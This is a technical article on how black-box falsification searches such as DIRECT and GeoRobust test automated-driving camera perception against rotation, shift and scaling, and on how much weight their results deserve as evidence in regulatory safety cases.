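# Black-box falsification testing as evidence for perception robustness in safety cases

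## Safety cases, camera perception and the search for counterexamples

Black-box falsification testing searches for inputs on which a machine-learning model fails. A tester submits altered versions of an image, sees only the model's outputs, and uses them to choose the next alteration. In automated driving, the model is a perception component, the software that identifies objects, lanes or positions from camera images. The tester makes small alterations, rotating the image by a degree or two, shifting it sideways, or enlarging it slightly. A counterexample is an input that makes the model violate a stated requirement.

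The results of falsification testing matter mostly to the people who write and read safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A counterexample plainly belongs in a safety case, but it is much less clear how to treat a search that ran for thousands of queries and found none.

### What a safety case contains

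A safety case for an automated vehicle starts with a broad claim, usually that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The writers break it into narrower claims until they reach ones that evidence can support. For example, "the vehicle stops at stop signs" depends on "the perception component detects stop signs in time", which depends in turn on "detection still works after small changes in how the camera is mounted". They might support that last claim with a test report. The argument is the reasoning that connects these levels. A log of 10,000 passed images, for instance, supports a claim about the road only if someone explains why those images resemble what the vehicle will meet there. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them, such as "all the test images came from one camera".

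*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety argumentation" for the reasoning alone and "safety case" for the reasoning together with its supporting documents. Engineers often draw the reasoning in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language in which claims branch down to evidence.

The manufacturer writes the safety case. Its managers read it before releasing the vehicle, approval authorities read it before allowing the vehicle on the road, and a court may read it after a crash. Loba and colleagues complain that much of the car industry still assembles the argument at the end of development, from whatever documents exist by then. They warn that building an argument around existing evidence biases it, and they connect this bias with severe incidents in aviation. Robustness testing is vulnerable to the same bias. Rotating an image in software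 takes almost no effort, so a safety case can easily end up with a well-supported claim about rotation and a poorly supported one about dirt on the lens.

### Legal requirements as of December 2026

The widest demand for safety cases comes from WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations. It adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, describes the two texts adopted and their different legal force. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, among them the EU members, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether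 to turn it into law.

The UN Regulation and the template both cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, light and weather they are designed for. Such systems start at Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, where the driver may look away but must take over on request. The manufacturer must use an audited safety management system and a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A type-approval authority, which certifies vehicle models before sale, reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation. The template allows a designated assessor to review it.

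The binding text is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to the contracting parties on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it can be adopted is the end of January 2027.

The EU has had its own regulation on fully automated vehicles since 2022. It requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to provide documentation demonstrating that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and over its lifetime. This documentation is in substance a safety case. The scheme has so far been small, with registrations capped at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the cap, starting with automated valet parking.

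The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up an authorisation scheme for self-driving vehicles but leaves the detailed requirements for applicants, including what they must file, to secondary legislation.

As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force, according to Inside Global Tech. California's Department of Motor Vehicles finalised new regulations on 28 April 2026. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), from the law firm Covington, describes a more rigorous safety-case framework that applies to every manufacturer of autonomous vehicles. *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, from Transport Topics, reports that the safety case must address hardware, software and operational readiness. Applicants must also complete at least 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles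 and 500,000 for heavy ones.

These rules give manufacturers a good deal of freedom over what evidence to present. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained when presenting the UN texts in March 2026 that they rely more on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer that uses falsification results must therefore argue how much weight they deserve, and the authority must judge that argument without a fixed threshold.

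Three ISO documents shape how engineers make such arguments. ISO 26262 deals with faults, where hardware breaks or software does not meet its specification. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault, for instance because a sensor cannot detect an obstacle in certain light. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends both to AI elements such as trained models. Its scope covers properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing claim of no unreasonable risk.

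A detector that misses a tilted sign usually has no fault in the ISO 26262 sense, since the chip works and the code runs as written. The miss falls under ISO 21448 and, because the detector learned its task from data, also under ISO/PAS 8800. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026), warns against leaving such components unassessed. Its example is a hands-off driving function in a car whose driver remains responsible. The ISO 26262 analysis assigned the function no safety integrity level, but perception could still wrongly classify the road as suitable, and the driver would let go of the wheel at the wrong moment.

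Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They object that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they identify, while intensive testing of a perception system will always turn up some violation. If they are right, engineers cannot fix every counterexample before release, so the safety case has to identify which ones matter.

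### From lens to detected object

Light passes through the windscreen and the lens onto a sensor, which records brightness behind a mosaic of colour filters. An image processor turns the raw values into a colour picture, adjusting exposure and suppressing noise. Software then crops or resizes the picture to fit the neural network's input. Abbaspour and colleagues divide what follows into low-level perception, which picks out edges, textures and basic shapes, and high-level perception, which combines them into objects and scenes.

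For each object it finds, a typical detector outputs an upright rectangle (the bounding box), a class such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. Further software discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold and merges duplicates. A tracker then links the remaining boxes from one frame to the next, and the planner determines the response to them. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop in score from 0.51 to 0.49 removes the stop sign entirely, even though the network's output has barely changed.

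Three simple changes to the picture, rotation, translation and scaling, fit into one pair of equations. Place the origin at the centre of the image and let (x, y) be a point in it. The change moves that point to (x', y'):

x' = λ(x cos γ − y sin γ) + t_x

y' = λ(x sin γ + y cos γ) + t_y

Here γ is the angle of rotation, λ the scale factor, and t_x and t_y the horizontal and vertical shifts. With γ = 0, λ = 1 and no shift, the image does not change.

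Each parameter corresponds to a physical change in the camera or its mounting. A tilted bracket rolls the camera about its viewing axis, which in an ideal camera rotates the picture by the same angle. To a good approximation, a camera that points slightly too far left or right shifts the picture horizontally, and one that points slightly too high or low shifts it vertically. A replacement camera with a slightly longer focal length enlarges the picture, which makes λ greater than 1.

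In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide with a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees, a stop sign 75 cm across is about 125 pixels wide at 10 m and only 21 pixels wide at 60 m. If the distant sign is 600 pixels to the right of the centre and 200 above it, rotating the image by 2 degrees, enlarging it by 3% and shifting it 58 pixels to the right moves the sign about 83 pixels to the right and 16 down. That is roughly four times the sign's width, but a person would have no trouble reading either image.

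The equations treat the scene as a flat photograph, so they ignore differences in depth. If the same camera moves 10 cm sideways, a sign at 10 m shifts by 17 pixels and a sign at 60 m by 3, whereas t_x shifts both equally. Software that applies the equations also has to estimate new pixel values by interpolating between the original ones, and it fills the empty wedges that rotation leaves at the edges with black or copied pixels. A detector can fail because of this filling even when it would have handled the rotation itself.

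### What must stay the same and what must move

A requirement on a detector must specify how each output should respond when the image changes. An output is invariant if it should stay the same and equivariant if it should change along with the image. When the image shifts, for example, the class must remain "stop sign" and the box must move with the sign. Hu, Salay and colleagues base their definition of a robustness requirement on this distinction in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. Such a requirement consists of a formally defined transformation, a range for its parameters, and a statement of whether each output is invariant or equivariant over that range. They add that no detected object may disappear and no new one may appear.

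Rotation shows why the wording needs care. Detectors draw upright boxes. If a tester rotates a square box by 2 degrees and draws a new upright box around its corners, the new box is 3.4% wider. An octagonal stop sign rotated by the same angle needs a box only about 1.4% wider. The tester has to decide which box is correct and how much deviation to tolerate. Most measure deviation with intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

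The parameter range also needs justification. Hu and colleagues base it on human vision, on the principle that a detector should cope with any change that leaves human perception intact. Using a model of visual noise perception, they found that people would not see random noise up to a variance of 0.067 in one street photograph. When they added noise with a variance of only 0.001, YOLOv4, a widely used object detector, relabelled a sign as a traffic light and detected a car that it had missed in the clean picture.

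Both changes violate the requirement as written, but the second looks like an improvement. Invariance measures agreement with the detector's earlier output, so a detector that misses the same car every time passes. A safety case that relies on invariance therefore needs separate evidence that the original outputs were correct. A range based on human vision also doesn't show how far cameras tilt in service, so a manufacturer would check mounting tolerances and repair records for that.

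### The stop-sign claim

One claim serves as the running example from here on:

> In daylight, the perception component detects a stop sign 10 to 60 m away under camera roll of up to 2 degrees and shift and scale changes of up to 3%.

"Detects" means that the component outputs a box with the class "stop sign" in the right place, so the class is invariant and the box is equivariant. The changes may occur together. Shifts are percentages of the image width, and the table gives their size for the camera described above.

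| Change | Allowed range | Typical physical cause | Largest effect in the example camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, γ | −2 to 2 degrees | Tilted mounting | 34 pixels at the left and right edges, halfway up |
| Shift, t_x and t_y | −3% to 3% of image width | Camera pointing about 2 degrees off | 58 pixels everywhere |
| Scale, λ | 0.97 to 1.03 | Replacement camera with another focal length | 29 pixels at the left and right edges; under 1 pixel in the width of a sign at 60 m |

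The claim covers every stop sign in daylight, at every distance in the interval, under every combination of changes in the parameter range. A search over γ, λ, t_x and t_y explores only the combinations of changes, and only for the photographs the tester has. It cannot establish whether those photographs represent the signs on the road.

The claim also concerns single images, and a missed detection in one image does not necessarily mean that the car will fail to stop. A car at 50 km/h takes 3.6 seconds to cover the distance from 60 m to 10 m, and a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 108 images in that time.

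### Average performance and the worst case

Testers usually run a detector over a labelled dataset and report the share of objects it finds. Falsification measures worst-case rather than average performance. For each image, the tester searches for the change within the parameter range that harms the output most, and counts the image as a success only if the output is still acceptable after that change.

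The two figures can differ widely. If a detector fails on every image in 1% of the parameter range, a test that applies one random change to each image will show about 99% success, even though the worst-case change makes the detector fail on every image. Random testing can still find this weakness, since 300 trials on a single image have a 95% chance of hitting the failing region. If that region shrinks to 0.01% of the range, the same chance takes about 30,000 trials. This is why there is interest in searches that use the detector's output from each trial to choose the next one.

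Which figure matters more depends on what changes the camera's angle. Vibration changes it slightly from frame to frame, so after one bad frame the next is probably fine. A bent bracket gives every stop sign the same roll until someone recalibrates the camera. For a bent bracket, an average over random angles is too optimistic. The image-by-image worst case is too pessimistic, because it may pick 1.4 degrees for one photograph and −0.6 for another, and no single bracket produces both. A tester concerned about bent brackets should also look for the single angle that degrades performance most across the whole set of images.

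Werling and colleagues imagine a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times. If their failures are independent, the chance that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole vehicle as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data. That saving is a strong reason to collect evidence on components.

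If the sensor with the clean record were the camera, and a slight tilt made it miss every pedestrian of a certain kind, its failure probability in encounters with them while tilted would be 1. Their formula would then give a risk of about 1 in 200 in those encounters, some 450 times the original figure. The 1,000 encounters would not have revealed this if the camera sat straight in all of them.

One valid counterexample refutes a claim that covers the whole parameter range, whereas a search that finds none has tested only a finite number of points. Hu and colleagues note that testing can show that a requirement is violated, but proving that it holds requires formal verification.

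### Why the tester may see only outputs

Many methods for finding a model's weak points use its gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Computing them requires access to the network's weights. A black-box, or query-only, search needs neither gradients nor weights, which has practical advantages.

Carmakers often buy perception systems from suppliers, who have commercial reasons to keep the model weights private. The 2026 EU amendment requires the manufacturer to extend its safety management to contracted suppliers through suitable arrangements, but a contract about processes does not necessarily give the manufacturer access to the model. An outside assessor is further removed from the supplier and may receive only a sealed device or a software interface.

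Even a manufacturer that owns the weights may prefer queries to gradients. The network in the vehicle is often a compressed version of the trained one. It runs on a special chip, after image processing and before score thresholds. Gradients of the original network describe only part of that chain, whereas a query passes through every stage the tester includes, in the form that will run on the road.

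Some black-box interfaces return only the final bounding boxes, so the tester learns whether the detector found a sign but not how close it came to missing it. Others also return a score for each class, so the tester can see a detection weaken before it disappears and steer the search toward inputs that weaken it further.

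## How query-only search works and what theory guarantees

A search method uses the model's scores to choose the next query. Designing one is easiest when the tester knows how fast the score can change. If 1 degree of rotation never changes the score by more than 0.5, a score of 0.9 at −2 degrees guarantees a positive score up to −0.2 degrees, so the tester needs no queries in between.

The smallest limit of this kind is the Lipschitz constant, written K. For a function f and any two points a and b,

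|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ K × distance(a, b)

The classic search method needs K as an input. Later methods work without it, but then nobody can tell from the queries alone how close the search has come to the true minimum.

### Search with a known constant

Piyavskii and Shubert designed the classic method in 1972 for functions of one variable. For example, it can be applied to one photograph of a stop sign, rotated by any angle from −2 to 2 degrees. The method searches for the angle that minimises the margin loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin loss means the model is wrong. If the model scores "stop sign" at 0.7 and its next best guess, "speed limit", at 0.2, the margin loss is 0.5.

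Suppose the margin loss changes by at most 0.5 per degree, and the tester measures 0.9 at −2 degrees and 0.5 at 2 degrees. Between these points, the loss cannot drop below a line that starts at either measurement and falls toward the other at 0.5 per degree. The two lines cross at 0.4 degrees, at a height of −0.3, which is the lowest value the loss could still take, so the tester queries 0.4 degrees next. If the loss there is 0.7, the new lines cross at −0.6 and 1.4 degrees, both at a height of 0.2. The loss therefore stays positive across the range, so three queries are enough to prove that no rotation between −2 and 2 degrees makes the model misclassify this photograph.

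With several parameters the lines become cones, and the limit at a point x is the highest cone above or below it:

f(x) ≥ max over all queries i of [f(x_i) − K × distance(x, x_i)]

In *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020) study the same method for finding a maximum, where it bounds the function from above instead of below. They note that no tighter bound follows from the same queries.

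The proof depends on the value of K. If the tester assumes 1 per degree instead of 0.5, the same three measurements allow a loss as low as −0.4, and the search has to continue. The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) notes that overestimating K can slow such methods considerably. Underestimating it is worse for a safety case, because the search then stops early with a false proof.

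Extra parameters also make it harder to compute where the cones cross. Bouttier and colleagues relate this task to constructing a Voronoi diagram, which maps each point to its nearest query. The computation needed to construct one grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### DIRECT: searching without the constant

DIRECT, a method of 1993 whose name is short for "dividing rectangles", needs no value for K. It cuts the parameter range into boxes and queries the centre of each one. If K were known, the lowest possible loss in a box would be

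f(c) − K × σ

where c is the centre of the box and σ is its size, measured from the centre outward. DIRECT selects every box that would have the lowest such value for at least one positive K, and divides those boxes further.

For example, take two small boxes of size 1/6, with losses of 0.3 and 0.6 at their centres, and a large box of size 1/2 with a loss of 0.8. The small box with a loss of 0.3 has the lowest possible value if K is below 1.5, and the large box does if K is above 1.5. The small box with a loss of 0.6 never does, so DIRECT divides only the other two. Small values of K favour boxes where the loss is already low, and large values favour big boxes that the search has hardly explored. Because DIRECT allows for every K, it divides both kinds in the same iteration.

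A second condition excludes boxes that are too small to offer a worthwhile improvement:

f(c) − K × σ ≤ f_min − τ × |f_min|

Here f_min is the lowest loss found so far and τ is a small tolerance. Because the required improvement is a fraction of f_min, adding a constant to the loss changes which boxes qualify. *Derivative-free optimization methods* notes that this can significantly affect DIRECT's performance. With a margin loss, the required improvement almost vanishes when f_min is near zero, where the model changes from correct to incorrect, and the search can waste queries on tiny boxes.

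DIRECT is still in use. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) applies the standard version to probabilistic models of systems. DIRECT's main weakness is that extra parameters use up queries even when they have no effect on the loss, because it divides boxes along every parameter.

### GeoRobust step by step

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, adapt DIRECT to images that a tester rotates, shifts and rescales. Their program, GeoRobust, looks for the combination of changes θ with the lowest margin loss:

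ℓ(θ) = F_y(T_θ(x)) − max over k ≠ y of F_k(T_θ(x))

In this formula, x is the photograph, T_θ(x) is the altered photograph, F_k is the model's score for class k, and y is the correct class. If ℓ stays above zero for every θ in the range, the model is robust on that photograph. Wang and colleagues wrote GeoRobust for classifiers, which assign one class to a whole image. The margin loss does not measure where a detector places its box, so a tester working on the stop-sign claim would need another loss for position.

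GeoRobust first rescales the parameter range to a cube with sides of length 1. For the stop-sign claim, the cube has four dimensions: rotation, horizontal shift, vertical shift and scale. The first query is the cube's centre, which is the unaltered photograph. GeoRobust then queries the points a third of the range above and below the centre along each dimension, which adds eight queries. The table lists all nine queries with invented losses.

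| Change to the photograph | Loss | Share of the range that its box receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1/81 |
| Rotation by −1.33 or 1.33 degrees | 0.55 or 0.70 | 1/3 each |
| Horizontal shift by −2% or 2% | 0.75 or 0.60 | 1/9 each |
| Vertical shift by −2% or 2% | 0.78 or 0.74 | 1/27 each |
| Scale 0.98 or 1.02 | 0.77 or 0.79 | 1/81 each |

The lowest loss, 0.55, came from a rotation, so GeoRobust first cuts the cube into thirds along the rotation axis. The two rotated photographs become the centres of the outer slabs. GeoRobust then cuts the middle slab along horizontal shift, the middle piece of that slab along vertical shift, and the remaining middle piece along scale. This order puts the lowest losses in the largest boxes, which the selection rule favours.

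GeoRobust measures the size of a box as half its longest side. Six of the nine boxes still span the full range of at least one parameter, so they have size 1/2. The other three are cubes of size 1/6, and their losses are too high for them to qualify for division. Standard DIRECT would now divide only the box around the rotation of −1.33 degrees. GeoRobust can divide up to α boxes of each size. Wang and colleagues mostly set α to 2, so it would also divide the box around the horizontal shift of 2%.

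This second iteration takes ten queries. Six combine the rotation of −1.33 degrees with a shift or a change of scale, and four combine the horizontal shift with a vertical shift or a change of scale. GeoRobust sends all ten images through the network in one batch. A graphics processor handles a batch almost as quickly as a single image, so dividing more boxes adds many queries but little time.

The first iteration changes one parameter at a time, the second changes at most two, and no query can change all four before the fourth iteration. The search also never queries the exact ends of each parameter's range, because it queries only the centres of boxes. For rotation, the outermost queries lie at 1.33, 1.78 and 1.93 degrees after one, two and three divisions. If the model performs worst at the full 2 degrees, the search only approaches that point gradually. A tester can cover this gap with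 16 extra queries, one for each combination of extreme values of the four parameters.

The search stops when it reaches a limit on iterations, queries or depth, or when no box qualifies for division. The depth limit is the number of times the search may cut a box along each dimension. A limit of 5 keeps every side at 1/243 of the range or longer, so the search has to look elsewhere once it has examined a promising spot closely enough. The depth limit also caps the number of queries at 3^(nD) for n parameters and a depth limit of D. With one parameter and a depth limit of 5, the cap is 243. Wang and colleagues report an average of 244 queries for such runs, so GeoRobust in effect tried the whole grid. With four parameters and a depth limit of 6, the cap is about 280 billion, so the search reaches the iteration or query limit first.

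### Why resampled images change smoothly

The theory behind DIRECT assumes that the loss is continuous. In GeoRobust, the loss depends on both the software that alters the image and the network that scores it.

The software works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it computes which point of the old image belongs there. That point usually falls between pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, a procedure called bilinear sampling. If the sampling point lies a quarter of the way from a black pixel (0) to a white one (1), the result is 0.25. In general, the value V at a sampling point (x, y) is

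V = Σ_h Σ_w U_hw × max(0, 1 − |x − w|) × max(0, 1 − |y − h|)

where U_hw is the old pixel in row h and column w. Only the four neighbours of the sampling point have a weight above zero.

Wang and colleagues prove that V changes at a bounded rate as each parameter changes. If the sampling point moves sideways, V changes at a rate equal to a weighted average of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is at most 1 per pixel of movement when brightness runs from 0 to 1. The sampling point in turn moves by at most the image width W or height H for each unit of change in the rotation and scaling terms. Multiplying these rates gives, for the scale factor λ,

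|∂V/∂λ| ≤ max(cos γ) × (W + H)

where γ is the rotation angle. Similar limits hold for the other parameters. Since an image has finitely many pixels, the whole image also changes at a bounded rate.

The lemma shows that a Lipschitz constant exists for the resampling stage, but the value it gives is too large to be useful. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the formula allows a pixel's brightness to change by about 27 as the scale goes from 0.97 to 1.03, although brightness can't change by more than 1.

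If the network also has a Lipschitz constant, the product of the two constants is a valid bound for the whole chain. Wang and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that convolutional networks and vision transformers, two common designs, have such a constant, and do not prove it for particular models. They also note that computing a network's smallest constant exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Whether real networks have constants small enough to be useful is an empirical question.

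This reasoning fails for thresholded scores, because the output jumps at the threshold and a function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant. The theory applies to the scores before thresholding, so an assessor whose interface returns only the final boxes cannot use it without constructing a smoother loss.

The range also needs care. The rotation matrix that Wang and colleagues print multiplies only the cosine terms by the scale factor λ, which slightly changes the angle. When λ is 1.03, a setting of 2 degrees rotates the image by only 1.94 degrees. The difference is small, but if a safety case covers rotations up to 2 degrees, the tests should too.

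### How many iterations the guarantee needs

Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues limits the gap between the lowest loss the search has found and the true minimum. After T iterations with n parameters,

lowest loss found − true minimum < K × (T + 1)^(−1/n)

Here K refers to the unit cube. Equivalently, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of ε after at most about (K/ε)^n iterations.

The proof relies on every iteration dividing at least one of the largest boxes. Fewer than 3^(nd) iterations are therefore enough to cut every box d times along each side. The true minimum lies in one of these boxes. The search has queried the centre of that box, where the loss exceeds the minimum by at most K × 3^(−d). Expressing d in terms of T gives the theorem.

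Suppose K/ε is 100, as it would be if K were 20 and the tester wanted to know the minimum to within 0.2. The right-hand column of the table shows the resulting query limits. Those for one and four parameters come from Wang, Xu and colleagues. Those for 24 parameters come from *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which restates the theorem for driving detectors fed by six cameras.

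| Parameters | Example | Iterations for K/ε = 100 | Query limit in published runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rotation | 100 | 2,000 |
| 4 | Rotation, two shifts and scale | 10^8 | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| 24 | Two shifts and two scale factors for each of six cameras | 10^48 | 2,000 to 2,500 |

With one parameter, the guarantee can be achieved well within the query limit. With four, the number of iterations required is more than 30,000 times the query limit, and each iteration takes at least two queries. Even with one query per iteration, a single photograph would take 28 hours at 1,000 queries a second.

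With 24 parameters, the theorem is of no practical use. Cutting every side of the cube once produces about 280 billion boxes. Even if the search could complete 2,500 iterations, the theorem would guarantee only that the lowest loss found is within 0.72 K of the true minimum. The first query, at the centre of the cube, already guarantees a gap of at most 0.5 K, because no point in the cube is more than half a side from the centre along any parameter.

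A better algorithm would not remove the exponent. *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert Algorithm and Its Variants* (2021) recounts an older result that the Piyavskii–Shubert method is minimax optimal, meaning that no other algorithm has a smaller worst-case error. Its guaranteed error still shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/n), the same rate as in Theorem 1.

These figures are worst-case bounds for the hardest loss function with a given K, whose values give the search almost no information about where the minimum lies. Many functions are easier. Bouttier and colleagues replace n in the exponent with a number that reflects how quickly the set of nearly optimal points shrinks around the best one. For a function shaped like a smooth bowl, this number is n/2, so a search over four parameters would need on the order of 10^4 iterations instead of 10^8. For a linear function it is zero,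 and the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy.

Bouttier and colleagues prove these rates for the Piyavskii–Shubert method with a known upper limit on the slope. The rates do not automatically apply to GeoRobust, but they make it plausible that a search can find the worst rotation and shift in a few hundred queries, although the tester cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular search has found them.

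Their proof also requires less smoothness. The function may jump anywhere except at its optimum, as long as it does not fall away from the optimum faster than some fixed slope. In a falsification search, changes close to the most harmful one must therefore be nearly as harmful. If a model failed only at exactly 1.3172 degrees, no search could be expected to find that angle.

Noise increases the number of queries needed. A sealed device that includes a real camera may return slightly different scores for the same scene, and the tester then has to repeat each query and average the scores. In the analysis by Bouttier and colleagues, this adds 2 to the exponent, so the figure of 10^8 queries for four parameters would become roughly 10^12.

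### What a finished search establishes

Suppose GeoRobust stops and reports a negative loss of −0.1. The tester then has a counterexample, and its validity doesn't depend on continuity or the value of K, because anyone with the model can apply the same change to the same photograph and check the model's answer. The only remaining doubts concern the test itself, such as whether the label was correct or whether the black wedges at the edges of the rotated image caused the error.

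A positive lowest loss is much harder to interpret. If the loss is continuous, DIRECT converges to the true minimum as the number of queries grows without bound, because its queries eventually come arbitrarily close to every point in the range. *Lipschitz-inspired HALRECT Algorithm for Derivative-free Global Optimization* (2022), which presents a relative of DIRECT, notes that the loss only needs to be continuous near the minimum. But if the search stops after 2,000 queries, nothing is guaranteed about the loss between the tested points. The depth limit weakens the convergence guarantee further, because boxes that reach the limit stop shrinking.

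Wang and colleagues try to close this gap with a lower bound that GeoRobust can compute whenever it stops. For each pair of neighbouring queries, it divides the difference in loss by the distance between them. The result is an observed slope. GeoRobust takes the largest one, K̂, and uses it in place of the unknown K:

estimated lower bound = ℓ(c) − K̂ × σ̄

Here c is the centre of the box with the lowest loss, and σ̄ is half the sum of that box's side lengths. If the estimated bound is above zero, GeoRobust counts the photograph as verified. If the bound is below zero but the lowest loss is above zero, the photograph remains undecided.

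An observed slope cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on all slopes. It can easily be smaller, since the steepest part of the function may lie between two queries. Replacing K with K̂ therefore never makes the bound more conservative and may make it too optimistic. The 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues describes the recorded slopes as approximating a lower bound on local Lipschitz constants, but a valid proof needs an upper bound.

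A verification method is sound if it never declares a model robust when the model is not. GeoRobust's "verified" is an estimate by this standard, although the comparison table in the 2023 paper lists the method as having a guaranteed lower bound.

### A dip that counts as verified

In this hypothetical example, the rotation range is scaled to run from 0 to 1. The loss is 1 everywhere except in a V-shaped dip that begins at 0.20, reaches −1 at 0.22 and returns to 1 at 0.24. The loss falls by 2 over a distance of 0.02, so K is 100. In the stop-sign claim, the model would misclassify the sign at angles between −1.16 and −1.08 degrees.

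A search with a depth limit of 3 divides the whole range into 27 intervals and queries the centre of each. Twenty-six queries return a loss of 1. The query at 0.204 lands on the side of the dip and returns 0.63. Neighbouring queries lie 0.037 apart, so the largest observed slope is 0.37/0.037, or 10. Each interval extends 0.0185 to either side of its centre, and the estimated lower bound is

0.63 − 10 × 0.0185 = 0.44

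This is above zero, so the photograph counts as verified. But the true minimum is −1, and it lies in the interval whose centre returned 0.63.

The only condition Wang and colleagues place on their bound is that the box with the lowest loss must contain the global minimum. A tester cannot check this without knowing where the minimum is. In the example the condition holds, and the bound is still wrong by 1.44, because the argument also requires a steep enough observed slope. The loss drops by 1.63 between the centre of the interval and the bottom of the dip, so the observed slope K̂ would have to be at least 88, but the search observed 10.

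If the tester had known that K was 100, the same 27 queries would have given a correct lower bound of −1.22, and the tester would have known to continue. One more division queries 0.216 and finds the counterexample, with a loss of −0.60.

The published runs used depth limits of 5 and 6, so a one-parameter run would have found this dip. But a deeper search can still miss narrower dips. If the dip were nine times narrower and nine times steeper, and lay in the corresponding place, the search would compute the same bound of 0.44 at a depth of 5. With four parameters, cutting every box to a depth of 3 would take 531,441 queries, far beyond the published limits, so most of the range would remain more coarsely divided than in the example.

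The model fails on 2% of the range. The regular grid misses that part every time, while 27 random queries have a 42% chance of hitting it at least once.

When there are several parameters, another problem is that the bound depends on their units. The printed formula measures slopes and distances in each parameter's own units, then multiplies the largest slope by the combined distance. In the stop-sign claim, suppose that changing either rotation or scale by a third of its range changes the loss by 0.1. For a box whose sides are one ninth of each parameter's range, the formula subtracts 1.13 from the lowest loss if the tester records rotation in degrees, but only 0.04 in radians. A photograph with a lowest loss of 0.5 would be verified in radians and undecided in degrees. Computing the slopes in the rescaled cube, as the 2024 paper does, removes this dependence on units, but it doesn't make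 the observed slope an upper limit.

A natural remedy is to multiply the observed slope by a safety factor. *An Efficient Global Optimization Algorithm with Adaptive Estimates* (2022) discusses methods that depend on such a factor, called the reliability parameter, and estimate a separate Lipschitz constant for each part of the range. In the dip example, a factor of 8.8 would have been enough for a valid bound. But a tester who sees 26 results of 1 and one of 0.63 has no reason to choose 8.8 over 2, and a steeper dip would need a larger factor.

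Bouttier and colleagues argue that, without prior information about how smooth a function is, no algorithm can accept a desired accuracy, stop on its own and guarantee that it has reached that accuracy. For any such algorithm, a function could have a spike tall enough to break the guarantee and narrow enough to fall between the algorithm's queries. Even with a known limit on the slope, a search that must certify its own accuracy can need more queries than one that only has to find a good point, because it also has to rule out the rest of the range. A "verified" result from a finite black-box search therefore depends on a slope limit that the tester has to justify by other means, such as an analysis of the model's weights.

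## Experiments on image classifiers

A finite search cannot prove that no failures exist, so its practical value depends on how reliably it finds them when they do. Researchers have measured this reliability mostly on image classifiers, where errors are easy to count because each predicted class is either right or wrong.

### Random choice, gradients and grids

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to roughly 10% of their size. Their largest test used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared several ways of choosing the rotation and shift for each photograph, including a grid of 775 settings that combined 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts.

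| How the tester chose the change | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| No change | 75.96% |
| One random change | 63.39% |
| 200 gradient steps from a random start | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 47.83% |
| Worst of the 775 grid points | 31.42% |

A single random rotation and shift lowered the model's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the worst change on the grid lowered it by about 45. The gradient method had full access to the network's weights but did barely better than a single random change. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the model's error against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a method that climbs the nearest slope gets stuck. For rotations and shifts, a tester who can only submit queries is therefore at little disadvantage.

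Ten random draws worked well because some images fail over much of the range. Most images had only a few harmful grid points, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more of the grid. If a fifth of the range is harmful, ten random draws have an 89% chance of finding at least one failure. The harmful angles for a single image were scattered, with safe angles in between, so a pass at 10 and 14 degrees does not rule out a failure at 12.

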